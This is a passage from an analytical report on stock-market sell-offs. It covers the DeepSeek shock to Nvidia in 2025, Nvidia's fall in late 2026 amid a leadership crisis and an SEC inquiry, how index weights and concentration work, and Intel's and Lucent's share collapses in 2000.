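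By these estimates, selling alone cannot explain Nvidia's fall. Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion on the Friday. If the price falls 2 percent for every 1 percent of the company sold, a 17 percent fall requires net sales of 8.5 percent of the company, or nearly $300 billion, three times the value of all the shares traded that day. The single-share figure of 2 percent may be too low here because investors were also selling Nvidia's closest substitutes. But even at the whole-market figure of 5 percent, the fall requires net sales of about $118 billion. This is still more than the entire turnover, much of which must have been traders buying and selling the same shares within the day. The leveraged fund's $1.7 billion of sales would have lowered the price by between 0.1 and 0.25 percent.

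These estimates mostly describe effects over periods longer than a day. Selling could push a price down further for a few hours, before slower investors arrive to buy, but that extra fall should then reverse.

The main criticism is that the estimates don't separate a change in price from a change in expected return, which is what investors use to decide whether to hold a share. If the price jumps from $100 to $101 and investors expect it to fall back within a month, they expect to lose about 1 percent by holding the share that month, and many will sell. If they expect the higher price to last ten years, it lowers their return by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, and few will sell. A researcher who sees few sales after a lasting price change may therefore conclude that investors hardly respond to prices, when their expected return barely changed. Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026),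 in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, show that the standard estimates are severely biased when price changes are persistent or predictable. *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* finds a different bias, which makes the standard estimates understate how far purchases move prices. The range of 1 to 2 percent for a single share is therefore much less certain than it appears.

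### Testing the positioning explanation

A share price should recover once forced selling ends, but stay down if investors sold because they learned something. The evidence from Nvidia is mixed. The next day, its shares regained about 7 of the 17 percentage points they had lost, but a month later, before the company's February earnings report, they were still 8 percent below their price before the fall.

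The effects of dealers' hedging and leveraged funds usually disappear by the next close, so Tuesday's rebound puts a rough upper limit of 7 points on them, unless fresh bad news hid part of the recovery. The true figure is probably well below that. The average share traded on Monday at 15 percent below Friday's close, which leaves only 2 points of the fall for any late pressure. According to the Goldman note, most of the selling also came early in the session, whereas leveraged funds trade near the end. Speculators trading ahead of the funds could have moved some of the funds' effect to the morning, but Zhao's model predicts little of this at American fund sizes.

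A rebound can also come from information. Suppose that on Monday investors saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth half as much, and on Tuesday, after reading analysts such as Colello, a one-in-five chance. The price would rise by about 8 percent even if no one had been forced to sell. Conversely, investors who stay out of AI shares for years can keep the price low all that time without having learned anything, which is why Gabaix and Koijen expect some price pressure to last. Even temporary pressure can be hard to see in prices. *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance* (2026) gives the example of a share that would have gone from $100 to $110 to $112. If forced buying lifts the first close from $110 to $111 and the share still ends at $112, the reversal appears as a smaller second gain, not as a fall.

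Later prices also leave it unclear whether forced selling played a part in the fall. In the week after it, hedge funds bought individual shares at the fastest pace in more than three years, especially those of chip and software companies, according to The Daily Upside. By late March they were selling technology shares at the fastest pace in six months, according to Fortune (2025), but investors were also worried about tariffs by then. The new high in June came after months of evidence that companies were still buying chips. It suggests that investors had been too pessimistic in January, but they could have misjudged the news without anyone being forced to sell.

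Which shares fell is better evidence, and it mostly supports news as the explanation. Apple and Meta both rose, although they belonged to the same crowded trade as Nvidia. Companies that sell computing equipment or the electricity to run it lost the most, while those that buy it did much better, with small gains for Amazon and Meta. Someone who had read about DeepSeek but knew nothing about investors' positions could have predicted most of this.

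The power companies are the main exception. Vistra fell much further than Nvidia, although it sells electricity to all kinds of customers and its sales to AI companies were mainly a hope for the future. Investors had bid up power shares over the previous year, and a rush to take those profits would explain the size of the fall better than DeepSeek's training costs do. Shares that hedge funds favoured also did much worse than those they bet against, by a margin Goldman called a six-standard-deviation move. But the favourites were largely AI companies, so either explanation could account for the gap.

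The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 by Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, gives a rough comparison. The model was near the best available, but its price was much closer to those of its leading rivals than DeepSeek's had been. Between 15 and 17 July the S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent, as it had in January 2025, but Nvidia fell only 4.6 percent. Rival Chinese AI companies lost the most, with Zhipu AI down 35 percent and MiniMax down 17 percent. Investors seem to have responded to the content of each release, since only DeepSeek's suggested that AI would need fewer chips. Taboga warns against treating this as proof, because a war scare and a wider fall in chip shares also affected prices on those days.

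News about costs probably started the fall and determined which companies it hit. Crowded positioning more likely explains why week-old news moved prices so far in one session, and why power shares fell further than Nvidia. I don't think the evidence supports putting a percentage on how much of the fall came from positioning.

### Positioning in 2026

Investors entered 2026 with more debt and more confidence than a year earlier. Goldman Sachs (2026) reported that hedge funds' gross leverage, the total of their bets in both directions relative to their capital, reached a record at the end of 2025. It also reported that in May they were taking profits on chip shares and insuring themselves against a general market fall. Fund managers remained optimistic in Bank of America's August survey, where the percentage holding more stocks than usual was 56 points higher than the percentage holding fewer,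 the widest gap since November 2021, according to Eastmoney's *美银调查* (2026).

That changed in the November survey, which covered 169 managers with $461 billion in assets. The net overweight for technology shares, which is the same kind of gap, dropped from 37 to 12 points in a month, the largest fall since June 2006. Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026) points out that this measure counts managers rather than money, so the drop does not mean they had sold two-thirds of their technology shares. Just over half expected at least one big cloud company to announce a capital spending cut within six months, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Cash had fallen to 3.6 percent of their assets, which left them little to buy with if prices dropped.

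Managers still named chip shares as the most crowded trade. They had done the same in August, two weeks before Nvidia's report sent its shares up 8.7 percent, so the label is a poor predictor of which way a share will move next. It is a better indication of how many holders might want to sell at once if bad news comes.

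## Nvidia's fall in November and December 2026 and its effect on the stock indexes

Chip shares were still the most crowded trade when bad news came out about Nvidia, the largest chip company. Nvidia's share price set a record on 6 October 2026 and had fallen almost 45 percent by 4 December, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). During that period, the company reported that its revenue had doubled in a year. Two of the sharpest falls, on 20 November and 4 December, followed news about regulators, a late filing and a customer's sales, not Nvidia's results. Nvidia had been the most valuable member of the S&P 500, so its fall shows how far one company can pull down an index.

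### The results of 17 November

Nvidia published its results after the close on Tuesday 17 November. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026), revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, against a consensus of about $109 billion, and the company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, against a consensus of about $125 billion. The 6 percent revenue beat was the widest since February 2024.

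Nvidia exceeded its August guidance by more than the usual allowance for its cautious forecasts. An investor who added the customary 5 percent to that guidance would have expected $113.4 billion, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion more.

Before the earnings report, option prices implied that Nvidia's shares would move 8.5 percent in either direction, or about $335 billion of market value, according to 金融界's *期权交易员预计英伟达财报后市值波动约3350亿美元* (2026). That was more than twice the average move after the previous eight reports, and up from the 5.4 percent implied in August. Chris Murphy of Susquehanna said investors had cut their holdings of the shares while buying call options, a cheap way to profit from a rebound.

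Nvidia's shares jumped 2.7 percent on the morning of 18 November, quickly lost the gain and closed down 2.9 percent, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street sees its longest losing streak since June* (2026). It was their lowest close since June 2025, according to 财联社's *美股收盘：英伟达再挫3%创16月新低，标普五连跌* (2026). The move was only a third of what options had implied for the earnings report. Two days later the shares fell 14 percent on unscheduled news, which the implied move for an earnings report does not cover.

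### Leadership, regulators and doubts about AI spending

Nvidia's board opened an investigation on 8 November into whether chief executive Jensen Huang had broken company policies or American law. Huang resigned a few days later, and finance chief Colette Kress took over. At the start of the results call on 17 November, the new chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring Huang back, so investors heard about record sales while the company's leadership was uncertain. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

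The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was investigating Nvidia, including whether its disclosures had misled investors. On Friday 20 November, Reuters added that the inquiry covered potential accounting issues (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia's accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008*). One of the New York Times' sources said the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges. Press reports pointed to a change Nvidia had made the year before, when it began sorting revenue by customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. Singapore, through which a great deal of revenue had passed, then disappeared from the breakdown.

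Nvidia's shares fell 14.01 percent that Friday to close at $125.53, ending their worst week since the 2008 financial crisis (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*). The company lost about $490 billion in market value that day, close to Alphabet's one-day loss in October.

Doubt about a company's accounting can lower its share price more than a missed forecast can, because investors base every later forecast on the reported figures. A 14 percent fall would be fair if, for example, investors saw a 28 percent chance that the company was worth half what they had thought. However, nobody had shown that any figure was wrong, and many such inquiries end without action.

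Nvidia's adjusted profit rose 21 percent between the August and November reports, from $2.22 to $2.68 a share, but its share price fell 45 percent between the close after the August report and 20 November. The price-to-earnings multiple, based on annualised profit, dropped from about 26 to 12. As with Oracle, the whole fall came from a lower multiple.

Published figures give rough estimates of Nvidia's value at two points in the slide. On 17 November, a $335 billion move was equal to 8.5 percent of the company's value, which implies a total of $3.9 trillion. The shares had by then fallen 17 percent since the start of the previous week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). August's $442 billion gain came from a rise of $18.32 a share, which implies about 24.1 billion shares and a value of $3.0 trillion at the 20 November share price.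 Ma puts the loss since the October peak at $2.7 trillion.

| Period | Nvidia's market value, $tn | Change | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October to 6 November | 5.7 to 4.7 | −17% | Customers' results, interest rates, US elections |
| 6 to 17 November | 4.7 to 3.9 | −17% | Board investigation, Huang's resignation |
| 17 to 20 November | 3.9 to 3.0 | −23% | Results, SEC inquiry |
| 20 November to 3 December | 3.0 to 3.4 | +13% | Huang's reinstatement |
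| 4 December | 3.4 to 3.2 | −8% | OpenAI's revenue, delayed filing |

Nvidia had therefore lost about $1 trillion in market value before the board opened its investigation. By then, Alphabet's fall had renewed doubts about AI spending, and the yield on ten-year government bonds stayed above 5 percent, which raises the discount rate for distant profits. On 5 November, *Nvidia Is the Biggest Bet in Your Index Fund* (Mauck, 2026) described the shares falling on a morning without any company news. The leadership crisis and the inquiry fit the next two stages better, but the wider sell-off in AI shares continued through both, so the table can't show what caused each trillion of the loss.

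Investors regained some confidence when Huang returned. Trading in Nvidia options reached a record 11 million contracts, although few of the largest trades were bets on further gains, according to *Das gab es noch nie!: Nvidia* (2026). On 2 December the shares fell more than 3 percent because lawmakers still doubted Huang's explanations of how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital said investors had given Huang a pass "but lawmakers and regulators have not", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

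### Two reports on 4 December

The Wall Street Journal reported during Tokyo trading that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15 percent gain to a 7 percent loss by the close, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Tokyo closes hours before New York opens, so the news moved AI shares before American investors could trade on it in a regular session.

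Semafor then reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report, the 10-Q, with the SEC. The 10-Q covers risks and accounting in more detail than the earnings release, and Nvidia normally files it on the day it announces results. Kress had said three days earlier that she still expected to file on time.

Nvidia confirmed the delay and disclosed a material weakness in its internal controls, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts might get past the company's checks. In its notice, the company attributed the weakness to the conduct of senior management and said it had caused no misstatement in earlier accounts. But Nvidia also withdrew its earlier conclusion that its controls were sound, and told investors not to rely on its auditor's report on them. Nvidia had last missed a quarterly deadline in 2006, during a review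 of its stock options, and later restated its results.

Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, thought Nvidia probably missed its SEC filing deadline because it needed time to add disclosures after Huang's testimony to the Senate on 3 December. If so, he thought the delay would not matter much. He said a restatement of past results would worry investors more. *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) also links the delay to the testimony.

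Nvidia's shares closed down 7.81 percent. Comparing them with the shares of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom helps to separate the causes, because both companies also sell AI chips but neither had a late filing or an investigation of its chief executive.

| Day | Nvidia | AMD | Broadcom | Nvidia minus the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | −2.9% | +5.3% | +3.6% | −7.4 points |
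| 4 December | −7.8% | −8.0% | −7.8% | +0.1 points |

The first row comes from 财联社, and AMD's and Broadcom's figures in the second row come from The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). On 18 November Nvidia's shares did far worse than its rivals', though its results had beaten forecasts by a wide margin. The most obvious possible explanations are the leadership question and the SEC inquiry, which the rivals did not share. On 4 December Nvidia's shares did no worse than its rivals', which suggests that most of their fall came from news about the whole industry.

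The comparison is imperfect on both days. Customers who leave Nvidia may buy from AMD or Broadcom, so part of the rivals' gain on 18 November may have been a response to Nvidia's trouble. Subtracting that part would count the trouble twice. On 4 December the comparison probably understates the effect of Nvidia's trouble. José Torres of Interactive Brokers said that Huang's testimony had raised fears of stricter export controls, which would hurt AMD too. News reports written around the close also mention only Semafor's story, so investors probably learned the details of the weakness too late to affect the closing price, and Nvidia kept falling in evening trading.

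Companies that rent out AI chips fell further than those that make them. CoreWeave lost 12.2 percent and Nebius 11.5 percent, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. Shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, rose 4.1 percent. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted there, interpreted this as customers moving between AI companies rather than a collapse in demand. Chip makers could still lose if no rival took over OpenAI's orders for computing power.

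### Index weight and the fall in the S&P 500

A company's index weight is its share of the index's total value. The S&P 500 weights its members by the market value of the shares that the public can trade, leaving out large blocks held by founders and other insiders. The index's return for a day is the sum of each member's weight times its return:

index return = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₅₀₀*r*₅₀₀

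A company with a weight of 5 percent that falls 8 percent therefore takes 0.4 percentage points off the index.

We estimate that Nvidia made up about 5.2 percent of the S&P 500 before its fall on 4 December. The level of the index is the value of its members' tradable shares divided by a number called the divisor, which was about 8.5 billion at the end of 2025. At the 3 December close of 7,406, those shares were therefore worth about $63 trillion. Nvidia's tradable shares, about 96 percent of its total, were worth about $3.3 trillion.

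The S&P 500 fell 1.47 percent on 4 December and its technology sector fell 3.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). If technology made up 35 percent of the index, about its weight at the end of 2025, the fall divides like this:

| | Weight | Return | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5.2% | −7.8% | −0.41 |
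| Oracle | 0.3% | −9.5% | −0.03 |
| Other technology companies | 29.5% | −3.0% | −0.89 |
| All other sectors | 65% | −0.2% | −0.14 |
| S&P 500 | 100% | −1.47% | −1.47 |

Nvidia accounted for about 30 of the 109 points the index lost, or a little over a quarter. Other technology companies, including AMD, Broadcom and Micron, accounted for about three-fifths. Oracle fell by a larger percentage than Nvidia but had little effect, partly because the index leaves out the roughly 40 percent of its shares that its co-founder Larry Ellison owns.

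The returns in the two "other" rows are what remains after subtracting the known figures, so they depend on the assumed weight of technology. Other sectors would have contributed −0.25 points with a weight of 32 percent and almost nothing with a weight of 38 percent. Nvidia's contribution is the same in either case.

### Breadth

Breadth compares how many of an index's members rose on a day with how many fell. The Associated Press reported that an hour before the close on 4 December, the S&P 500 was down 1.5 percent, although more of its members had risen than fallen. Breadth counts every member equally, while Nvidia has hundreds of times as much influence on the index as the smallest member.

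Health care shares rose 1.6 percent and makers of everyday consumer goods 1.0 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). That day's jobs report helped them. It showed that employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, so traders expected fewer interest rate rises in 2027 and bond yields fell. Without this unrelated news, fewer shares would probably have risen.

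The S&P 500 fell by about as much in the DeepSeek sell-off, when most of its members also rose. The same method gives Nvidia a weight of 6.5 percent then, so its 17 percent fall took 1.1 percentage points off the index, about three-quarters of the total decline. In December 2026 the selling reached many more technology companies. The number of members that rose cannot distinguish the two days, so finding out whether one company or an industry pulled an index down requires multiplying each company's weight by its return.

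The S&P 500 can also stay nearly flat when Nvidia falls. On 2 December, Nvidia's drop of more than 3 percent lowered the index by about 0.2 percentage points, but seven of the eleven sectors rose and the index closed down only 0.04 percent. On 18 November, Nvidia accounted for about 0.17 percentage points of the index's 0.23 percent fall, and Amazon's 3.8 percent rise offset much of the loss from other shares. On 20 November, Nvidia's 14 percent fall would by itself have lowered the index by about 0.75 percent.

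Other indexes use different weights. The Dow Jones Industrial Average covers 30 companies and weights them by share price, so a company's size does not affect its weight. On 18 November, when the insurer UnitedHealth lost 10.2 percent, the Dow fell 1.11 percent, much more than the S&P 500. The Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, rose 0.42 percent that day because gains at Amazon and Broadcom outweighed Nvidia's loss. A headline saying that "the market" fell because of Nvidia may therefore be true of only some indexes.

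### Concentration in 2000 and 2026

An index is concentrated when a few companies make up much of its value. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up a record 43 percent of its value in July 2026, according to Greenberg (2026) in *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*. On 6 October, the day of Nvidia's record, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft alone made up more than 21 percent, also a record, according to Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record* (2026).

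By the usual estimate, the ten largest companies made up about 27 percent of the S&P 500 at the dot-com peak in March 2000. Microsoft, Cisco and General Electric, then the three largest, together made up about 13 percent.

Nvidia's fall has made the index somewhat less concentrated. By the method above, Nvidia's weight dropped from about 8.4 percent at its peak to 4.9 percent after the close on 4 December. If the other nine companies had kept their July weights, the top ten would now hold about 40 percent. This figure is rough because Alphabet and others have moved a good deal since July, but concentration would have to fall much further to return to its 2000 level.

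The mix of the largest companies has also changed. The ten largest in March 2000 included the oil company Exxon Mobil, the retailer Walmart and the bank Citigroup, whose profits had little to do with internet spending. Most of the largest companies in 2026 sell or buy AI equipment. Their shares do not always move together, because news that helps buyers can hurt sellers, as in the DeepSeek sell-off.

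In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011), Xavier Gabaix, who later helped develop the inelastic markets hypothesis, examined why shocks to individual companies don't cancel out in national output. If an economy had a million equal companies, and each one's output varied independently by 12 percent a year, total output would vary by 0.012 percent, which is 12 percent divided by the square root of a million. Real economies contain a few very large companies, so the shocks average out much less.

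Gabaix used American data from 1951 to 2008 to test how much shocks to individual large companies affect the whole economy. For each of the 100 largest companies, he subtracted the group's average growth in sales per employee from the company's own, to isolate what was particular to that company. He then weighted the result by the company's sales relative to national output. These company-specific shocks explained about a third of the variation in the growth of output per person. The method assumes that subtracting the average removes all common shocks, but an oil price rise that helped a few of the companies and hurt the rest would still look company-specific.

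The same arithmetic applies to a share index. Suppose each company's own news moves its shares by a standard deviation of 2 percent a day, independently of the others. The effect on the index is 2 percent times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With the top ten equal in size, and the other 490 members equal too, this gives:

| Index | Top ten's weight | Daily index movement from company news alone |
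|---|---|---|
| 500 equal companies | 2% | 0.09% |
| March 2000 | 27% | 0.18% |
| July 2026 | 43% | 0.28% |

On these assumptions, company news alone moved the index about 50 percent more in 2026 than it would have in 2000. That movement is still small compared with the S&P 500's ordinary daily movement of around 1 percent. Concentration matters when one of the largest companies moves by 10 or 15 percent, or when its news changes what investors think of the others.

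### What Nvidia's reports add to the index's expected move

Option prices on Nvidia can be used to estimate roughly how much its shares will move the S&P 500 on the day after an earnings report. Before the November report, Nvidia made up about 6 percent of the index and its options implied a move of 8.5 percent in the shares, so Nvidia alone could be expected to move the index by about 0.5 percent up or down.

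Nvidia's report raises the S&P 500's expected move by less than the 0.5 percent expected from Nvidia alone, because variances add. Suppose the index's ordinary daily standard deviation is 1 percent, which means an average move of 0.8 percent. An expected 0.5 percent from Nvidia corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.64 percent. The combined standard deviation is √(1² + 0.64²), or 1.19 percent, which means an average move of 0.95 percent. Nvidia's report therefore adds about 0.15 percentage points to the index's expected move.

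This is a minimum, because it ignores the effect on other companies. If companies worth a quarter of the index moved a quarter as far as Nvidia in the same direction, they would add another 0.5 percent, raising the average index move to about 1.3 percent. Traders can measure the full effect from index options that expire each day, using the method in the Intel example, but they have to allow for other scheduled news. On 18 November the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also published the minutes of its October meeting, in which almost all officials thought a further rate rise would probably be appropriate in December. The price of an index option for that day reflected both events.

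### When one report moves other companies

An earnings report affects other shares more when investors learn more about those companies from it. Patton and Verardo (2012), in *Does Beta Move with News?*, measured this effect through beta, the percentage a share tends to move when the market moves 1 percent. Most researchers estimate beta over months, but Patton and Verardo used prices from within each day to estimate it daily for members of the S&P 500 between 1996 and 2006.

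On the day of an earnings announcement, the average company's beta rose by about 0.16, then returned to normal two to five days later. The rise was larger after big surprises in either direction, and for companies whose results were more informative about the rest of the market. Patton and Verardo attribute the rise to learning. When a company reports unexpectedly good profits, investors also raise their forecasts for similar companies, so the company's share price and the market move together more than usual.

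A very large company's beta also rises mechanically, because its own jump is part of the index's return. An effect of 0.16 for the average company between 1996 and 2006 is therefore little help in estimating the effect for Nvidia in 2026.

Savor and Wilson (2016), in *Earnings Announcements and Systematic Risk*, found that investors earned a reward for holding shares of companies due to report earnings. From 1974 to 2012, a portfolio of these companies, updated each week, returned 9.9 percent a year more than a portfolio of companies not due to report. They argue that earnings reports carry news about the whole economy, so an investor can't remove the risk by holding shares in many companies. In support, they found that returns on announcing companies predicted later profits across the economy. Shares of companies that reported early in the season also returned more than shares of those that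 reported late.

The extra return is small for any single report, at about 0.2 percent a week, while options implied that Nvidia might move 8.5 percent in a day. The difference between early and late reporters is more useful here, because Nvidia reports about three weeks after its largest customers, whose spending plans already give investors a lot of information about its sales. That may be why its November results did so little to lift other shares. Micron rose 1.5 percent early on 18 November but closed down 1 percent, and CoreWeave lost 4.1 percent. AMD and Broadcom rose, but good news about demand should have lifted Nvidia too. In early December investors learned more about AI demand from OpenAI, which has no listed shares and publishes no quarterly report.

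Index funds also expose many people's savings to a few very large companies. These passive funds hold every company in an index in proportion to its weight, and many investors have switched to them from active funds, whose managers choose shares. In *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, a paper first circulated in 2020, Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng report that passive funds held less than half a percent of the American stock market in 1993 and 16 percent in 2021.

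About $8.40 of every $100 that savers put into an S&P 500 fund at the October peak went into Nvidia. Jiang and colleagues argue that money flowing into index funds raises the largest companies' prices by a larger percentage than other companies' prices, even though the funds buy each company in proportion to its size. Someone who thinks a small company is overpriced can bet against it with little risk, because its swings hardly affect a diversified portfolio. A bet large enough to offset index funds' purchases of a very large company leaves the investor heavily exposed to that company's news, so fewer people will make it. The resulting high price makes the company's swings larger in dollars, which discourages such bets further.

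The evidence is that after money flowed into S&P 500 funds, the prices and company-specific volatility of the index's largest members rose the most. Flows may also follow good news about large companies, so it is hard to tell whether the flows or the news caused the increases. The theory concerns gradual flows over months and years, so it might help explain how Nvidia came to make up 8.4 percent of the index, but not why it fell 14 percent on one Friday.

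Index funds did not have to sell when Nvidia fell. A fund that holds Nvidia in proportion to its market value still does so after the price drops, without trading, whereas a leveraged fund must sell to restore its leverage ratio. An index fund has to sell only when savers withdraw money, and it then sells some of every stock it holds, in proportion to its weight in the index. Savers still bear the loss. Mauck pointed out that a retirement account can hold Nvidia through three different funds, so people who had bought several funds to spread their risk owned more of the same company.

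## Intel's revenue warning of September 2000

Intel's place in the stock market in 2000 was much like Nvidia's in 2026. It was the largest maker of processors for personal computers and earned billions of dollars a quarter. In August it was the only company in the world worth more than $500 billion, according to *Valuing Intel* (Cornell, 2000). On 22 September its shares fell 22 percent, after it forecast that sales growth for one quarter would be a few percentage points lower than investors had expected.

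### The forecast and the fall

Intel published its warning after the market closed on Thursday 21 September, with nine days left in the quarter. Intel (2000) expected revenue to be only 3 to 5 percent higher than the previous quarter's $8.3 billion, and blamed weak demand in Europe. It also lowered its gross margin forecast from 63 or 64 percent to 62 percent.

Accounts differ on what growth Intel and analysts had forecast before the warning. Cornell reports that Intel had forecast 7 to 9 percent, while The Independent's *Chip maker blames Europe for sales alert* reports that it had given no target. Analysts had forecast 8 to 12 percent according to Cornell, and 6 to 8 percent according to Richtmyer (2000), in *Intel warning clobbers stock*. Each percentage point equaled $83 million in revenue, so the midpoint of Intel's new range was about $500 million below the midpoint of the analysts'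 range in Cornell and about $250 million below the one in Richtmyer.

Intel's shares closed at $61.48 before the warning. The next day they closed at $47.94, and 308 million of them changed hands, a record for any company, according to CNNfn (2000). McMillan (2000), in *Year of the big stock drop*, put the loss in market value at $91 billion, the largest one-day loss of the year. The price fell for two more sessions, to $43.31. By then Intel had lost $122 billion of its $413 billion market value, or 30 percent.

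Intel's price-earnings ratio rose from under 30 in October 1999 to over 55 in August 2000, according to Cornell, whose figures probably use the previous year's profit. Based on the roughly $1.75 a share that analysts forecast for 2000, the ratio was about 35 on the day of the warning. Lehman Brothers and Credit Suisse First Boston then cut their profit forecasts by about 6 percent, while the share price fell 22 percent, which lowered the ratio to about 29. The lower ratio therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the one-day fall.

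### Other technology shares

That evening investors sold shares across the personal computer industry. AMD, Intel's main rival, dropped from $27.56 to $23.94, and the computer makers Dell and Compaq each fell about 10 percent. The Nasdaq Composite fell 214 points in the first minutes of trading on Friday but closed only 25 points lower, at 3,804, a loss of 0.7 percent.

The S&P 500 closed almost unchanged. Its members were then worth roughly $13 trillion, so Intel's loss alone took about 0.7 percent off the index, but gains in other shares offset it. Investors moved money into drug makers and other defensive shares, and Hewlett-Packard rose after promising to meet its targets.

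Other chip companies did worse than the market index but far better than Intel. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which includes Intel, fell 5.9 percent, according to TradingMarkets' *Can stocks survive Intel's woes?*. Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, lost 4.8 percent, and AMD lost 6 to 8 percent, depending on the source. Among the big chip and computer makers that Cornell compared over three days, Dell had the second-largest fall, 6.4 percent, behind Intel, and Compaq rose.

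Cornell found this odd because Intel's chips went into those companies' computers, so a lasting drop in demand should have hurt them too. Investors seem to have been too calm about the others. Dell soon gave a similar warning, and Apple's shares fell 52 percent on 29 September after its own warning.

### What the lost sales were worth

Cornell tested whether the warning could justify the fall. He forecast Intel's cash flow for ten years, assumed 6 percent growth after that, and discounted the cash flows at 11 percent a year. He then adjusted the forecasts until their value matched Intel's price on 21 September. Matching that price required revenue to grow about 19 percent a year, from $36 billion in 2000 to $170 billion in 2009, with higher profit margins than Intel had averaged over the previous five years. More than 70 percent of the value came from the years after 2009.

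He next replaced the first two years with analysts' new, lower forecasts, and tried three assumptions about the later ones.

| Assumption about later sales | Fall in the share price |
|---|---|
| Intel makes up the shortfall by 2009 | 0.7% |
| Sales stay lower by the same number of dollars | 1.8% |
| Sales stay lower by the same percentage | 4.8% |
| Actual fall over three days | 29.6% |

To reproduce the actual fall, Cornell had to lower growth to about 14 percent a year, which cut projected 2009 revenue to $112 billion. He saw nothing in a statement about one quarter in Europe to justify that. He concluded that the price could not have been right both before and after the warning, and that it had more likely been too high before. Craig Barrett, who ran Intel, instead called the fall an overreaction.

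The calculation leaves out how a missed forecast can lower investors' trust in other forecasts. In October Intel's finance chief, Andy Bryant, said that European sales had been normal for the season and that Intel had expected "a phenomenal Q3" (Richtmyer 2000, *Intel beats lowered targets*). If Intel's managers had been too hopeful about the current quarter, investors had reason to doubt that the company would grow 19 percent a year for nine years. But one quarter is weak evidence for cutting the growth rate by five percentage points, so the best explanation seems to be Cornell's, that the warning prompted investors to give up a price they could hardly justify.

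He also blames analysts for encouraging the high price. In August their average recommendation was 4.85 on a scale where 5 is the strongest advice to buy. In the week after the warning, 12 analysts changed their recommendations, and all 12 lowered them even though the shares were much cheaper. But with an average of 4.85, hardly any analysts had room to raise a rating, so the 12 downgrades are weaker evidence about analysts' habits than they seem.

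### The next two years

| Date | Share price | Compared with 21 September 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2000 | $74.88 | +22% |
| 22 September 2000 | $47.94 | −22% |
| 26 September 2000 | $43.31 | −30% |
| 17 October 2000 | $36.19 | −41% |
| 7 December 2000 | about $32 | −48% |
| End of September 2001 | about $20 | −67% |
| End of September 2002 | about $14 | −77% |

On 17 October Intel reported record revenue of $8.7 billion, 5 percent more than in the previous quarter, and adjusted profit of 41 cents a share, although extra investment income supplied between 1 and 2 cents of that profit. Analysts had forecast 41 cents before the warning and had since lowered their forecast to 38 cents. The shares were by then 41 percent lower than before the warning.

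Intel's business got much worse after the September warning. In December it warned again, saying revenue would be flat instead of growing 4 to 8 percent because customers around the world had cancelled large orders, according to CNNfn's *Intel warns on revenue* (2000). A year after the first warning, Intel (2001) reported that quarterly revenue was down 25 percent and profit before acquisition costs was down 77 percent. In September 2002 Intel (2002) still expected quarterly revenue of only $6.3 billion to $6.7 billion. AMD's share price was $8.04 that month, according to CNNMoney (2002), down 71 percent in two years.

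Intel's revenue in 2009 was about $35 billion, a fifth of what was needed to justify the share price before the warning and less than a third of what was needed after it. Buyers at $43 were still far too optimistic. This doesn't prove that the sellers of September 2000 foresaw the slump, because the warning mentioned only Europe.

### Lucent and the falls of 2000

Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone network equipment, had a similar fall in January 2000. It had beaten expectations in every quarter since AT&T spun it off in 1996, and more Americans owned its shares than any other company's, according to The Irish Times' *Confidence in Lucent dips with profit warning*. On 6 January it forecast profit of 36 to 39 cents a share, when analysts expected 54. The shares fell 28 percent from $69 in late trading and closed the next day at $54, down 22 percent. Its rivals' shares also fell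 that evening, but after Lucent told analysts that its problems were specific to the company, Nortel rose 18 percent and Ciena 26 percent, according to CNNfn's *Lucent lags in heavy trade* (2000). Analysts cut their forecast to 37 cents, and Lucent missed that too, according to Computerworld's *Lucent Profits Miss Lowered Analyst Estimates*. By 21 December the shares were at $14.19, down about 80 percent for the year, according to CNNMoney's *Lucent sees big 1Q loss* (2000). The section on financing covers Lucent's loans to its customers.

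McMillan reports that by mid-October 2000, 47 members of the S&P 500 had lost at least 20 percent in a single day that year, and 14 had lost more than a third. Most of the largest percentage falls were in computer-related companies. Procter & Gamble, which makes soap and detergent, also lost more than 30 percent in a day, so decades of steady sales didn't always protect a company's shares from a large fall.

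### Why growth shares fall harder on bad news

Growth shares have a high price relative to the company's book value, which is its assets minus its debts as recorded in its accounts. Value shares have a low price relative to book value. Over the long run, growth shares have returned less than value shares, and economists disagree about whether this is because value shares are riskier or because investors expect too much of growth companies.

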